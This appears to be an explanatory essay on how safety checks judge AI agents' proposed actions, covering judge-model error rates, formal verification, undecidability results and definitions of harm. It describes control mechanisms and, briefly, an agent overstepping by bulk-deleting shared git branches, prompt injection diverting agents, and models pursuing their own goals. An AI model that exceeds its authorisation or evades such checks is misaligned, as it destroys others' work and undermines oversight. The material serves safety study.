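# Checking whether a proposed AI action is safe when safety cannot be fully specified or proven

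## What a safety check on a proposed action has to decide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A safety check is any procedure that decides whether such a step may take effect. It may be a fixed rule, an estimate of the probability of harm, a second AI model, a trial run in a closed environment (a sandbox) or a person reading an approval prompt. In some branches of engineering, people can prove that a component stays within specified limits. Most agent actions cannot be proven safe this way because nobody can list in advance every effect they would count as harmful, and a proof would also need an accurate model of what the action will do. Checks therefore rely on partial information and make mistakes, so a check should be judged largely by how often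 it allows harmful actions and how often it blocks safe ones.

### Between the proposal and the execution

Most agents work in a loop. The language model reads a user's request, reasons about it and writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next call, until the task is finished. A tool call is only text until the software executes it, so the safety check happens before execution, while the proposed action can still be stopped.

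Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write the check as a function:

yₜ = f(aₜ, Hₜ, u, T)

Here aₜ is the action the agent proposes at step t, along with the reasoning that led to it. Hₜ is the history of earlier actions, each paired with its output. The symbol u is the user's original request, and T, when available, describes the tools and the limits on their use. The function returns a safety label, yₜ.

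A case from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates these symbols. Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic, an AI company, whose engineers adapted the case from an internal log of incidents in which the agent had overstepped. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In git, a program for tracking versions of code, a branch is a named line of work. Branches can be local, on a developer's own machine, or remote, on a server the team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete every branch that matched.

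The request u is four words long, the history contains the list of branches, and the proposed action is the delete command. These inputs may not show whether a colleague is still working on one of the branches, or whether the user meant only the copies on a laptop. A check may also receive less information than the function allows. Anthropic's judge model (an AI model that rules on another model's actions) receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not the tool outputs, so its input would show that the agent had listed the branches but would not include the list.

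### Three answers and two kinds of error

A check can allow the action, block it, or escalate it. If the action is blocked, the agent usually receives the refusal and looks for another way. Escalating means passing the decision to a slower or more trusted judge, usually a person, while the action waits. For the branches, this might only require asking the user whether they meant the shared server or just their own machine.

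Anthropic's system blocks actions without involving the user until it has refused three in a row or twenty in a session. It then stops the agent and escalates to the user. If the agent is running with no user interface, the system ends the process instead, because nobody is there to answer. Mou and colleagues label actions safe, controversial or unsafe. These labels resemble the three answers a check can give, but "controversial" only describes the action, so whoever deploys the check still has to choose whether a controversial action should run, stop or wait for a person.

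The check can go wrong by allowing a dangerous action or by blocking a harmless one. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it allows. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it blocks. An action escalated to a person counts as neither error until that person rules on it, but reviewing it takes their time.

Mou and colleagues tested how well several models judged the safety of 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a test set in which planted text is meant to divert agents from ordinary tasks. Annotators had labelled 352 of the steps unsafe and 868 safe. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy and recall (the share of unsafe steps caught) that the researchers report.

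| Judge | Unsafe actions allowed (of 352) | Miss rate | Safe actions blocked (of 868) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0% | 540 | 62.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 346 | 98.3% | 13 | 1.5% |
| TS-Guard | 37 | 10.5% | 64 | 7.4% |

GPT-4o, an old general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, caught every unsafe step by blocking nearly three quarters of all the steps it saw. Qwen3Guard, built to moderate the text of prompts and replies, hardly reacted to tool calls. Yet Qwen3Guard was more accurate, at 70.6% against GPT-4o's 55.7%. A check that allowed every action would have scored 71.1% on the same steps, higher than both. Either error rate can be made to look good just as easily when it is reported without the other. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard for this task and scored it on labels they made themselves, although none of its training steps came from AgentDojo.

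The burden these rates place on users depends on how common dangerous actions are. In this test 29% of the steps were unsafe, but the share in ordinary work is presumably far smaller. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, a check with TS-Guard's rates would miss about one of them and block about 740 harmless actions, or roughly eighty false alarms for every danger caught.

Both rates also depend on someone first sorting the actions into dangerous and harmless. In another part of the same benchmark, which draws on a collection of harmful requests, the annotators labelled 210 of 731 steps unsafe and another 315 controversial. Mou and colleagues' strict scoring counts controversial steps as unsafe, which raises the unsafe share from 29% to 72%. Such a rule can change a judge's miss rate considerably even when the judge stays the same.

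### What the command will do, and whether it may

Some of the uncertainty about the branch deletion is factual: which branches match the pattern, whether any of them hold work that exists nowhere else, and whether the team could restore them. A person or a program can look most of this up. Git can list the matching names without deleting anything, and it can report which branches the main line of the code already contains. Deleting a remote branch removes the shared name for a series of changes. A colleague who has a copy can restore it, but changes that nobody else has may be lost permanently once the server clears them out. Some doubt may remain, but further investigation reduces it.

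Other questions are value-laden, meaning that the answer depends on what matters and how much, as well as on the facts. One is whether the user consented to this deletion. What the user had in mind is a fact the agent could ask about, but when the user has not said, somebody has to choose a rule for what counts as consent. Anthropic chose a strict rule, under which whatever the agent picks on its own initiative is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a request to clean up branches does not cover deleting them in bulk. A team with nightly backups and hundreds of dead branches might sensibly choose a looser rule that would allow the same command on the same facts.

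The check also has to decide whether the possible loss is acceptable. Tidying the branch list may delete someone's half-finished experiment, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much the experiment matters to the people who would lose it, which no Git command can show.

A safety check can answer one kind of question correctly and get the other wrong. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its judge model correctly identified the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user's words authorized it. Predicting the command's effects more accurately would not have corrected those errors.

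### Safety as acceptable risk

Safety engineers built this mixture of fact and value into their definitions long before there were AI agents. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is guidance from two international federations of standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk, which the guide also calls "acceptable", is one that people accept in a given context on the basis of society's current values. Some risk always remains after every protective measure (the residual risk), and safety depends on whether that risk is tolerable. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word "safe" where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers tend to take "safe" as a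 promise that nothing can go wrong.

The wording varies across standards, but the definitions still depend on values. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes a definition of unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) covers measuring risk and judging safety in separate chapters. Harold Davis recommended the book in his *Physics Today* editorial *Public safety* (1976) and drew from it the lesson that scientists and engineers can estimate a risk, but the public or its representatives must decide whether to accept it. For example, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate a given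 plant's risk, but the regulator could not have set those two limits by measurement.

A safety check has to estimate the risk of a proposed action and decide whether that risk is tolerable, so an estimate alone cannot settle whether the action may run. These two parts overlap, because risk includes severity and people disagree about how bad a given loss is. According to *Risk Analysis as Regulatory Science*, safety for a society consists of a reproducible assessment of risk plus a social consensus on what level is not tolerable. Society has no such consensus about changes to a git branch, so a check on an agent has to take its standard from other sources, such as the user's wishes, the team's habits or company policy, and these may conflict.

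Whoever sets that standard is also accepting risk on other people's behalf. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) argued that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. Users who agree to lose their own local branches are the only people exposed. If the deletion reaches the shared server, a colleague who never saw the request may lose work, and the user's approval does not obviously bind that colleague. A check based only on the user's approval would miss this. Anthropic's default rules accordingly have a separate group for actions that affect others, including changes to shared resources that the agent did not create.

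Fischhoff also held that people should weigh a technology's risks together with its benefits, which makes it harder to equate "safe" with "acceptable". A climber may reasonably accept the danger of Everest, but the climb is still dangerous. Likewise, a company might let an agent attempt a risky repair on a failing system because the outage is worse. "Allow" then means that the risk is worth taking. That is the right meaning for deciding whether to run the command, but it will mislead anyone who later reads the log and assumes that every allowed action was harmless.

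### One action or a whole system

Assessing a product or system under ISO/IEC Guide 51 is a large undertaking. The guide recommends that assessors first identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and everyone else the product affects. They then identify the intended use, the foreseeable misuse, and each hazard from installation to disposal. Finally, they estimate the risk to each group and reduce it until it is tolerable. The result may be presented as a safety case. Koopman (2025), who works on the safety of self-driving vehicles, describes a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. He adds that the case for an autonomous system must also address deliberate abuse and what happens when the system leaves that environment. A general-purpose agent has no specific application, and its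 possible uses have no obvious limit.

Checking a single action can be much easier than certifying a whole system. The full command is available, the server is in one particular state, and a known person made the request. The check only has to find out what this command would delete, not foresee every deletion an agent might propose. Caution is also less disruptive, because blocking one command or asking about it usually causes only a retry or a short delay, while refusing to certify a system may keep the whole product off the market.

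The check also doesn't have to establish why the agent proposed the action. Mou and colleagues trace unsafe tool calls to malicious users and to prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, but the branch deletion involved neither. Anthropic lists prompt injection, overeager helpfulness, honest mistakes and a model that pursues its own goal as causes, and the defence in all four cases is to block the action. Someone certifying the agent would have to distinguish these causes, because each would need a different fix.

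The advantage shrinks as actions accumulate. If one proposed action in a thousand is dangerous and the check misses a tenth of those, ten dangerous actions will run over 100,000 actions, and anyone assessing the whole system has to decide whether ten is tolerable. Several steps can also cause harm together when none looks alarming alone. An agent might write a script in one step and run it in the next, so Anthropic instructs its judge model to evaluate the contents of such a script and to treat a chain of joined commands as one action. The designer of a check first has to decide where an action begins and ends. An agent that deleted the old branches one at a time, with a separate approval for each, would remove the same branches from the server as the single command with the pattern.

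## What a proof of safety requires and where it stops

A programmer could prove that the branch deletion meets one safety rule, that no command may destroy the only copy of a change to the code. Because Git's behavior is documented and the server's contents are readable, a short program can check whether every change on the matching branches also exists on the main branch. If so, the deletion destroys no code. This proof is only as reliable as its description of Git and the server. It doesn't show whether a colleague still wanted the branches or whether the user had the right to delete them, because the rule covers neither.

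Engineers have long used formal verification, the field that produces such proofs, on software and hardware. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending it to AI systems. The paper argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may overlook a failure that users or attackers later find.

### Specification, world model and verifier

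The framework has three components. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs change the outside world. The verifier produces evidence that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. For the branches, the specification is the rule about only copies, the world model covers what Git does to the server, and the verifier is the program that compares the changes.

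Without a world model, an engineer can still prove facts about outputs, such as that the agent never issues a delete command containing a wildcard. Proving that nobody loses work requires a model of what the commands do. Dalrymple and colleagues want that model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can't be exact. They also want the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, so people must settle the value judgments when they write the specification, before anyone starts a proof.

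"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 2 uses learned models of cause and effect that people test against models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. A level 4 model comes with a proof that it is faithful to the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

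The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing, and the methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they could run forever. Only the top three levels count as strong guarantees. Level 8 provides a measure of how much the search has left uncovered when it stops. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for a person to read.

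Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so an untrusted AI system could search for it. People would have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would give if someone managed to build it. Applied to a coding agent, the levels might look like this:

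| Level | Kind of specification | Possible form for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent runs whatever it proposes |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | Reviewers read a sample of its actions and rate them |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A judge model reads "do not destroy other people's work" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | No command deletes a branch that holds unmerged changes |
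| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply some of the terms | No command sends out a confidential file, and a network decides which files are confidential |
| 5 | Many small parts that an AI writes and people audit | An AI drafts hundreds of access rules and engineers check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full formal definition of damage to the company's systems |
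| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | A formula that also settles whether a colleague's experiment was worth keeping |

Approval prompts and Anthropic's judge model resemble levels 1 and 2. Level 3 is routine in some kinds of engineering. At level 4, a proof can establish that the agent never sends out a file the network has marked confidential, but the proof remains valid even if the agent sends out a confidential file that the network failed to mark. Nobody has a method for reaching level 7.

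A narrow rule is easier to write but also easier to get around. The level 3 rule in the table would let an agent overwrite a branch with an empty history, since that is not a deletion. The framework's first suggestion is to use conservative rules, which demand more than safety strictly needs, such as forbidding any change to a branch the agent did not create. Its second is to specify the behaviour of the whole system when its parts are hard to define. For example, an engineer can require a self-driving car to keep its distance from every object without first defining "pedestrian". Neither approach helps much with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, partly because people disagree about what counts as "harm" in edge cases and partly because the outcome depends on what the person does with the advice.

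Learning the specification from people's choices can also fail, because most sources of data fit several different sets of preferences equally well. Even infinite data of the same kind would not show which set people hold.

### How errors in the world model accumulate

If the model is wrong, a valid proof may protect nobody. In the branch example, a colleague might upload a new change after the program has made its list and before the deletion runs. Dalrymple and colleagues give a small formula for this kind of error in a footnote. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and someone has proven that the system meets its specification over n steps according to the model. The probability that it does so in reality is then at least

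(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, this comes to 99.0% for 10 steps, 90.5% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000. Keeping 99% over 1,000 steps would require an e of about 0.00001, or one error in 100,000 steps.

These are lower limits because a wrong model does not always lead to harm, and if one faulty assumption causes most of the errors, they will cluster in a few runs and leave the others unaffected. But the formula assumes that the chance of an error at each step stays below e given that all earlier steps had no errors. If e limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, every run of 1,000 steps could contain exactly one error, and the proof would then give no confidence that a run of that length is safe.

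Engineers would have to estimate e by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, so the guarantee depends on an empirical estimate. Checking a single action requires the model to be accurate for only a few steps, which is one reason to prefer proofs about actions to proofs about whole deployments. That advantage gradually disappears when an agent takes thousands of actions under the same model.

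### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even with a perfect specification and a perfect world model, no single procedure can verify every program. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of a program's behavior, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack, such as "never sends the delete command." For any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

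The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) give a compact version of the argument in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. Suppose a checker A could always correctly decide whether a program stops. Someone could then write a program G that runs A on G's own code, loops forever if A predicts that G will stop, and stops if A predicts that G will run forever. A is wrong in either case, so no such checker exists.

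The step from halting to deletion is short:

1. Suppose a checker D always decides correctly whether a program will ever send the delete command.
2. Take any program P whose stopping is in doubt.
3. Write a new program Q that runs P inside a closed simulation and, once P has finished, sends the delete command.
4. Q sends the command exactly when P stops, so D's verdict on Q would settle whether P stops.
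5. No algorithm can settle that for every P, so D cannot exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to other properties by changing what Q does after P finishes.

The argument depends on D handling every program. It does not rule out a proof about one particular program, or a procedure that works for a restricted class, such as programs that must stop within a fixed number of steps. A checker may also answer "don't know". If it blocks every program it cannot prove safe, it can avoid letting any dangerous program through. But because safety is undecidable over all possible programs, a checker that covers them all this way will also block some harmless ones.

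Most proposed actions are much simpler than arbitrary programs. A checker can work out the effects of a delete command with fixed arguments on a server in a known state. The theorem matters more when an agent writes a script and asks to run it, although the checker can stop the script after a set time or accept only scripts in a simpler language.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) finds the same limit. It shows that even with a perfect "judge function", which labels any output acceptable or unacceptable, no program can decide for every AI model whether all its outputs would pass. If a model always stops and reads inputs of L bits, a computer could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, but 100-bit inputs would already require more than 10³⁰ tests.

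Their less demanding solution works like a check on proposed actions. If the judge function rejects the model's output, the system substitutes one already known to be acceptable. As long as the model stops, the combined system's output always passes the judge function. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is then writing the judge function. They also warn that an agent may loop forever even when each call to its language model ends, and suggest a counter that forces the loop to finish.

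### Papers that claim more

Several papers draw broader conclusions from the same mathematics. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), an early survey, lists dozens of theorems and concludes that the deductive ones rule out 100% guarantees for security. That is right for a procedure that must handle every system, but too strong for a single system with a fixed specification. The survey marks the uncontrollability of AI as proven "under degenerate conditions" and notes that other theorems have hidden assumptions that limit their use.

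Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, under strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is "trusted" if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve. The proof uses the program G again, but A may now abstain, and G stops unless A answers that it stops. A safe A can never give that answer, because G would then loop and the answer would be false. G therefore stops. Anyone who accepts that A is safe can follow this proof and so solve a problem that A cannot.

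This theorem limits a working safety check only slightly. The checker has to abstain on a program written to contradict it, and it could escalate that program to a person. The two researchers say that looser, practical definitions may allow all three properties to hold together.

Yao (2025) goes much further in *The Alignment Trap* and calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. Yao's result on verification is weaker than undecidability. It is that deciding whether a policy (a rule that assigns an output to each input) is safe on every input is coNP-complete. One bad input is enough to prove quickly that a policy is unsafe, but nobody knows a method that can always prove quickly that no bad input exists. A computer could still settle any one case by trying every input, though for a large system this might take longer than the age of the universe.

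Verification that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for some programs, and engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. Yao objects that a highly capable system will seek out edge cases, so the worst case becomes the normal one. That is a good reason to distrust average performance, but a checker can still refuse any program it fails to verify.

Another of the paper's theorems states that safe policies have measure zero, which means a random draw would almost surely never produce one. But in Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) fell below the chosen hazard limit of 1%. In June 2025, Yao described a computer-checked version of the main proofs as still in progress.

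*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), the most recent of these papers, argues that nobody can verify a system that is both safe and truly general. It is a single-author preprint, structured and edited with help from AI models. One of its corollaries is that an exhaustive search can still certify any one fixed, finite system. But no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite configurations, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The paper rightly warns that even the search within one fixed system can be impossibly slow in the worst case.

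Gumbau Mezquita then proves that, for systems that rewrite themselves, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next modification will preserve safety. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can hold a lasting certificate, but this does not follow. Suppose a program outputs 0, its modification rule turns 0 into 1 and 1 back into 0, and both outputs are acceptable. The program never stops changing, yet a two-line proof shows that it stays safe forever. The same rule may also turn an acceptable 2 into an unacceptable 3, as the theorem's assumptions require, without affecting that proof. In practice, a self-modifying AI could have a gate that allows a modification only when it comes with a proof of safety, though the gate would also block some harmless improvements.

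These results show that a designer who wants proofs has to restrict what the agent may submit or accept that the checker will sometimes have no answer. They do not rule out proofs for particular actions or programs.

### What engineers have proven so far

The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). In 2009, its developers proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what their specification describes. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, later put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, that those components held up under sustained attack by testers, even on a helicopter.

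A proof about software does not cover the chips that run it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The specification of the seL4 kernel concerns memory, permissions and other things inside the computer, so a program running on the kernel can still send a cruel message or delete a colleague's work if it has permission.

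Control engineers can prove that a drone will stay within a safe region, or put a limit on the probability that a robot will collide with something, as long as the equations in their model describe the machine. One method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If the quantity never rises, and the system would need more of it to leave the safe region, then the system stays inside. Checking a proposed function is much easier than finding one, so researchers now train neural networks to propose candidates, which a verifier then tests.

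Most proofs about neural networks themselves concern local properties, such as that no small change to a given image will alter the label a network assigns to it. In 2017 an early tool, Reluplex, checked aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 artificial neurons each, and later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters. A proof about one image does not cover a very different image, and it does not show that the original label was correct. No comparable proof exists that a large language model will choose acceptable actions.

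Size has been the main obstacle to proof. Ammann writes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, while AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing code. Her plan cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit is nearly twice as long as the seL4 code from 2009. It is an open question whether AI can reduce proof effort at the same rate, and proofs would still need specifications.

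### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, doubts that these successes will carry over to the dangers people fear most from AI. Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, quotes his objections at length and answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's basic objection is that mathematical proofs concern symbols, and any model of the physical world will be simplified and uncertain. He gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had proven that the onboard software was free of certain faults, but not that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

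Ammann agrees that no model is perfect but says a model can be useful without being exact. If a model correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, an engineer can rely on that limit without knowing the exact temperature. She wants models that overestimate the range of what could happen, so that a system that is safe in every case the model allows is also safe in reality. This also answers Dickson's point that a proof would need complete data on the starting state of the world. Predicting exactly what will happen would take complete data, but setting a limit on what can happen often takes much less.

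This kind of caution rules out some safe actions, as Ammann's example from biology shows. Dickson had argued that nobody should expect provably safe machines for making DNA. Ammann suggests testing whether any protein that a virus codes for could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting every sequence that might code for such a protein. This avoids simulating a whole human body, but she notes that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. It would miss sequences that do harm in other ways, such as by coding for a toxin. A more cautious model misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, and with enough caution it becomes useless. For example, a traffic model in which other drivers might do anything at all would classify every trip as unsafe.

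Dickson also accuses the framework's supporters of promising zero failure rates. Ammann replies that a guarantee can take weaker forms. Engineers might prove that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that the probability of overheating is at most 1%. An even weaker guarantee is a proof that an estimate will approach the correct limit as the computer runs for longer, though the estimate may still be wrong when someone has to act on it. Researchers have also worked on bounds for cases where nobody knows which theory of the world is correct.

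Dickson and Ammann disagree less about time than they first appear to. Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best, and Ammann thinks short periods may be enough. Operators could verify a system for a limited time and shut it down unless a new proof arrives before the time runs out. If the system has a simpler backup controller, the proof only has to show that the backup could still take over during the next couple of steps. The formula for model errors supports Ammann's view, since confidence falls as the number of steps grows. But some actions cause harm much later. For example, a customer may act on a message months after it was sent.

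Dickson and Ammann differ most over how much AI can help. Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but he thinks modelling and specification are harder, and he expects AI's help with them to come too late. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will draft models and produce surprising counterexamples, while human experts keep the models readable and check them. She does not want to fully automate the modelling, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could then build its errors into the guarantee.

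Ammann largely concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots. Natural language is such an open domain, she writes, that "formally specifying safety seems intractable in this context". She also considers the approach better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and software security than to problems that depend on what individual people do. An agent that edits files and sends messages raises both kinds of problem. Its file permissions are a promising subject for proof, but proving that its email will not mislead or hurt the reader would run into the difficulty Ammann describes with natural language.

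### Why ARIA changed its programme

The largest practical test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple designed the programme and published its first plan in early 2024. Its aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Part of the funding was for a team that would train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools.

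In November 2025 the agency announced that it had dropped that part. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, gives the speed of AI progress as the reason. Each new leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the needed skills without a special team. Applications for the funding were about to close, and he believed the programme would probably have chosen none of them. ARIA did not describe the change as a failure of verification.

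In the May 2026 plan, Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives the same reason for redirecting £18 million from the planned training of AI models to the programme's tools. The programme's wider aim is now to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration had been a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend.

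The new plan has ambitious goals for mathematics and more modest ones for controlling AI. Ammann wants open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, first for software and later for hardware, energy systems and medical devices. For some scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy, she expects verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so most of this is still untested.

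The plan also sets aside research on how the people a system affects could agree on the levels of risk in its specification. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to read and judge.

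## Why "harm" and "safe" resist exact definition

Anyone specifying how an agent should handle other people's files soon needs a word like "harm", which is hard to define exactly for four reasons. Rules end up applying to cases their writers never considered. Formal definitions of harm give wrong answers in some situations. Proxy measures of harm stop tracking it once a system tries to improve them. And people who see the same thing disagree about whether it is harmful.

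### Rules and unforeseen cases

Suppose a team tells its coding agent never to delete anyone's current work. "Current" is vague. A branch that someone changed this morning is current and one that nobody has touched for five years isn't, but there is no exact day when a branch stops being current. The team can fix this by choosing an arbitrary cutoff that a program can test, such as 90 days without changes.

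The word "anyone's" raises a different problem. When the team wrote the rule, only people made branches. Now the agent finds a branch that another AI agent made for an employee who has since left the company. The team never had to decide whether such a branch is anyone's work, and its earlier use of the rule doesn't provide an answer.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture" in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. He thought more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can find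 all the gaps in advance. A more ordinary example is "mother", which seemed precise until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it.

Speakers usually deal with such cases as they come up. Shapiro and Roberts write that people can decide the case, let the word take on two meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A safety check allows less time, because someone has to decide before the action runs.

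Philosophers dispute parts of Waismann's account. Many hold that words like "gold" refer to whatever natural kind science discovers, so their boundaries are fixed even if nobody knows them yet. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Neither point helps much in defining "harm" for a program, because "harm" is a poor candidate for a natural kind and a program cannot use a boundary that nobody knows.

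The best-known legal version of the problem is an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a public park, which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced in 1958. An ordinary car falls within what he called the core of the rule, and doubtful cases lie in a "penumbra" around it. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) lists some doubtful cases that people have raised since, including an ambulance, a stroller and a wheelchair. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) says Hart thought other legal theorists exaggerated the uncertainty of law because they concentrated on difficult appeals and overlooked the many easy cases. It may be similarly easy to exaggerate the uncertainty about agents' actions, since most of their commands only read a file or run a test.

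Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, argued that even the core meaning of a word does not settle whether a rule applies. He asked about a group that wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, yet it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose.

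The team's rule has the same weakness. If a colleague uploads a branch that contains a live password, deleting the branch at once may limit the damage, but the rule clearly forbids this. The team could add an exception for passwords, but would then need others for customer records and for files uploaded by mistake. A program that tests only the rule's wording cannot identify what these cases have in common, though a person who knows why the rule exists can.

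### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

A general definition of harm might avoid these lists. In the most common philosophical account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula, which in simplified form is

h = Σ P(y\*) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

Here y is the outcome that occurred, and y\* is an outcome that might have occurred if the agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. P(y\*) is the probability of that alternative, given what is known about the case. U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The formula sums over the alternatives, and the maximum ensures that only those better than the actual outcome add to the harm.

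In one medical example, half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the others, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 also has an 80% survival rate, because it cures 80% and kills 20%, but half of the patients it kills would have lived without it. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.1, or one patient in ten, while treatment 1 has none. An agent that looked only at survival rates could not distinguish the two, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

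The definition fails when the loss would have happened anyway. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a colleague's branch at two o'clock. A scheduled job would have deleted it at three, and the colleague would not have looked at it until the next day. She is no worse off than if the agent had done nothing, so by this definition the agent did not harm her. Yet the agent destroyed her work, and the scheduled job does not seem to excuse that.

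Philosophers call this problem preemption. In an example Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have. The philosopher Ben Bradley thought such counterexamples could not be overcome. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and suggested replacing it with more clearly defined concepts.

### Two repairs and what they leave open

Richens and colleagues keep the comparison but let the user exclude some of the action's effects from it. In the branch case, the agent's deletion removed the branch and left the scheduled job with nothing to delete. The simple calculation undoes both effects, so the job deletes the branch at three and the harm is zero. The repaired calculation undoes the agent's deletion but assumes the job still deletes nothing, as it did in reality. The branch then survives in the comparison, so its loss counts as harm.

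Someone still has to choose which effects to exclude. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two stories that share the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob, and some philosophers say that she did not harm the captive. To get both answers, one has to exclude Alice's effect on the other thief in the first story but include her effect on the torturer in the second. The causal model contains no basis for treating these effects differently.

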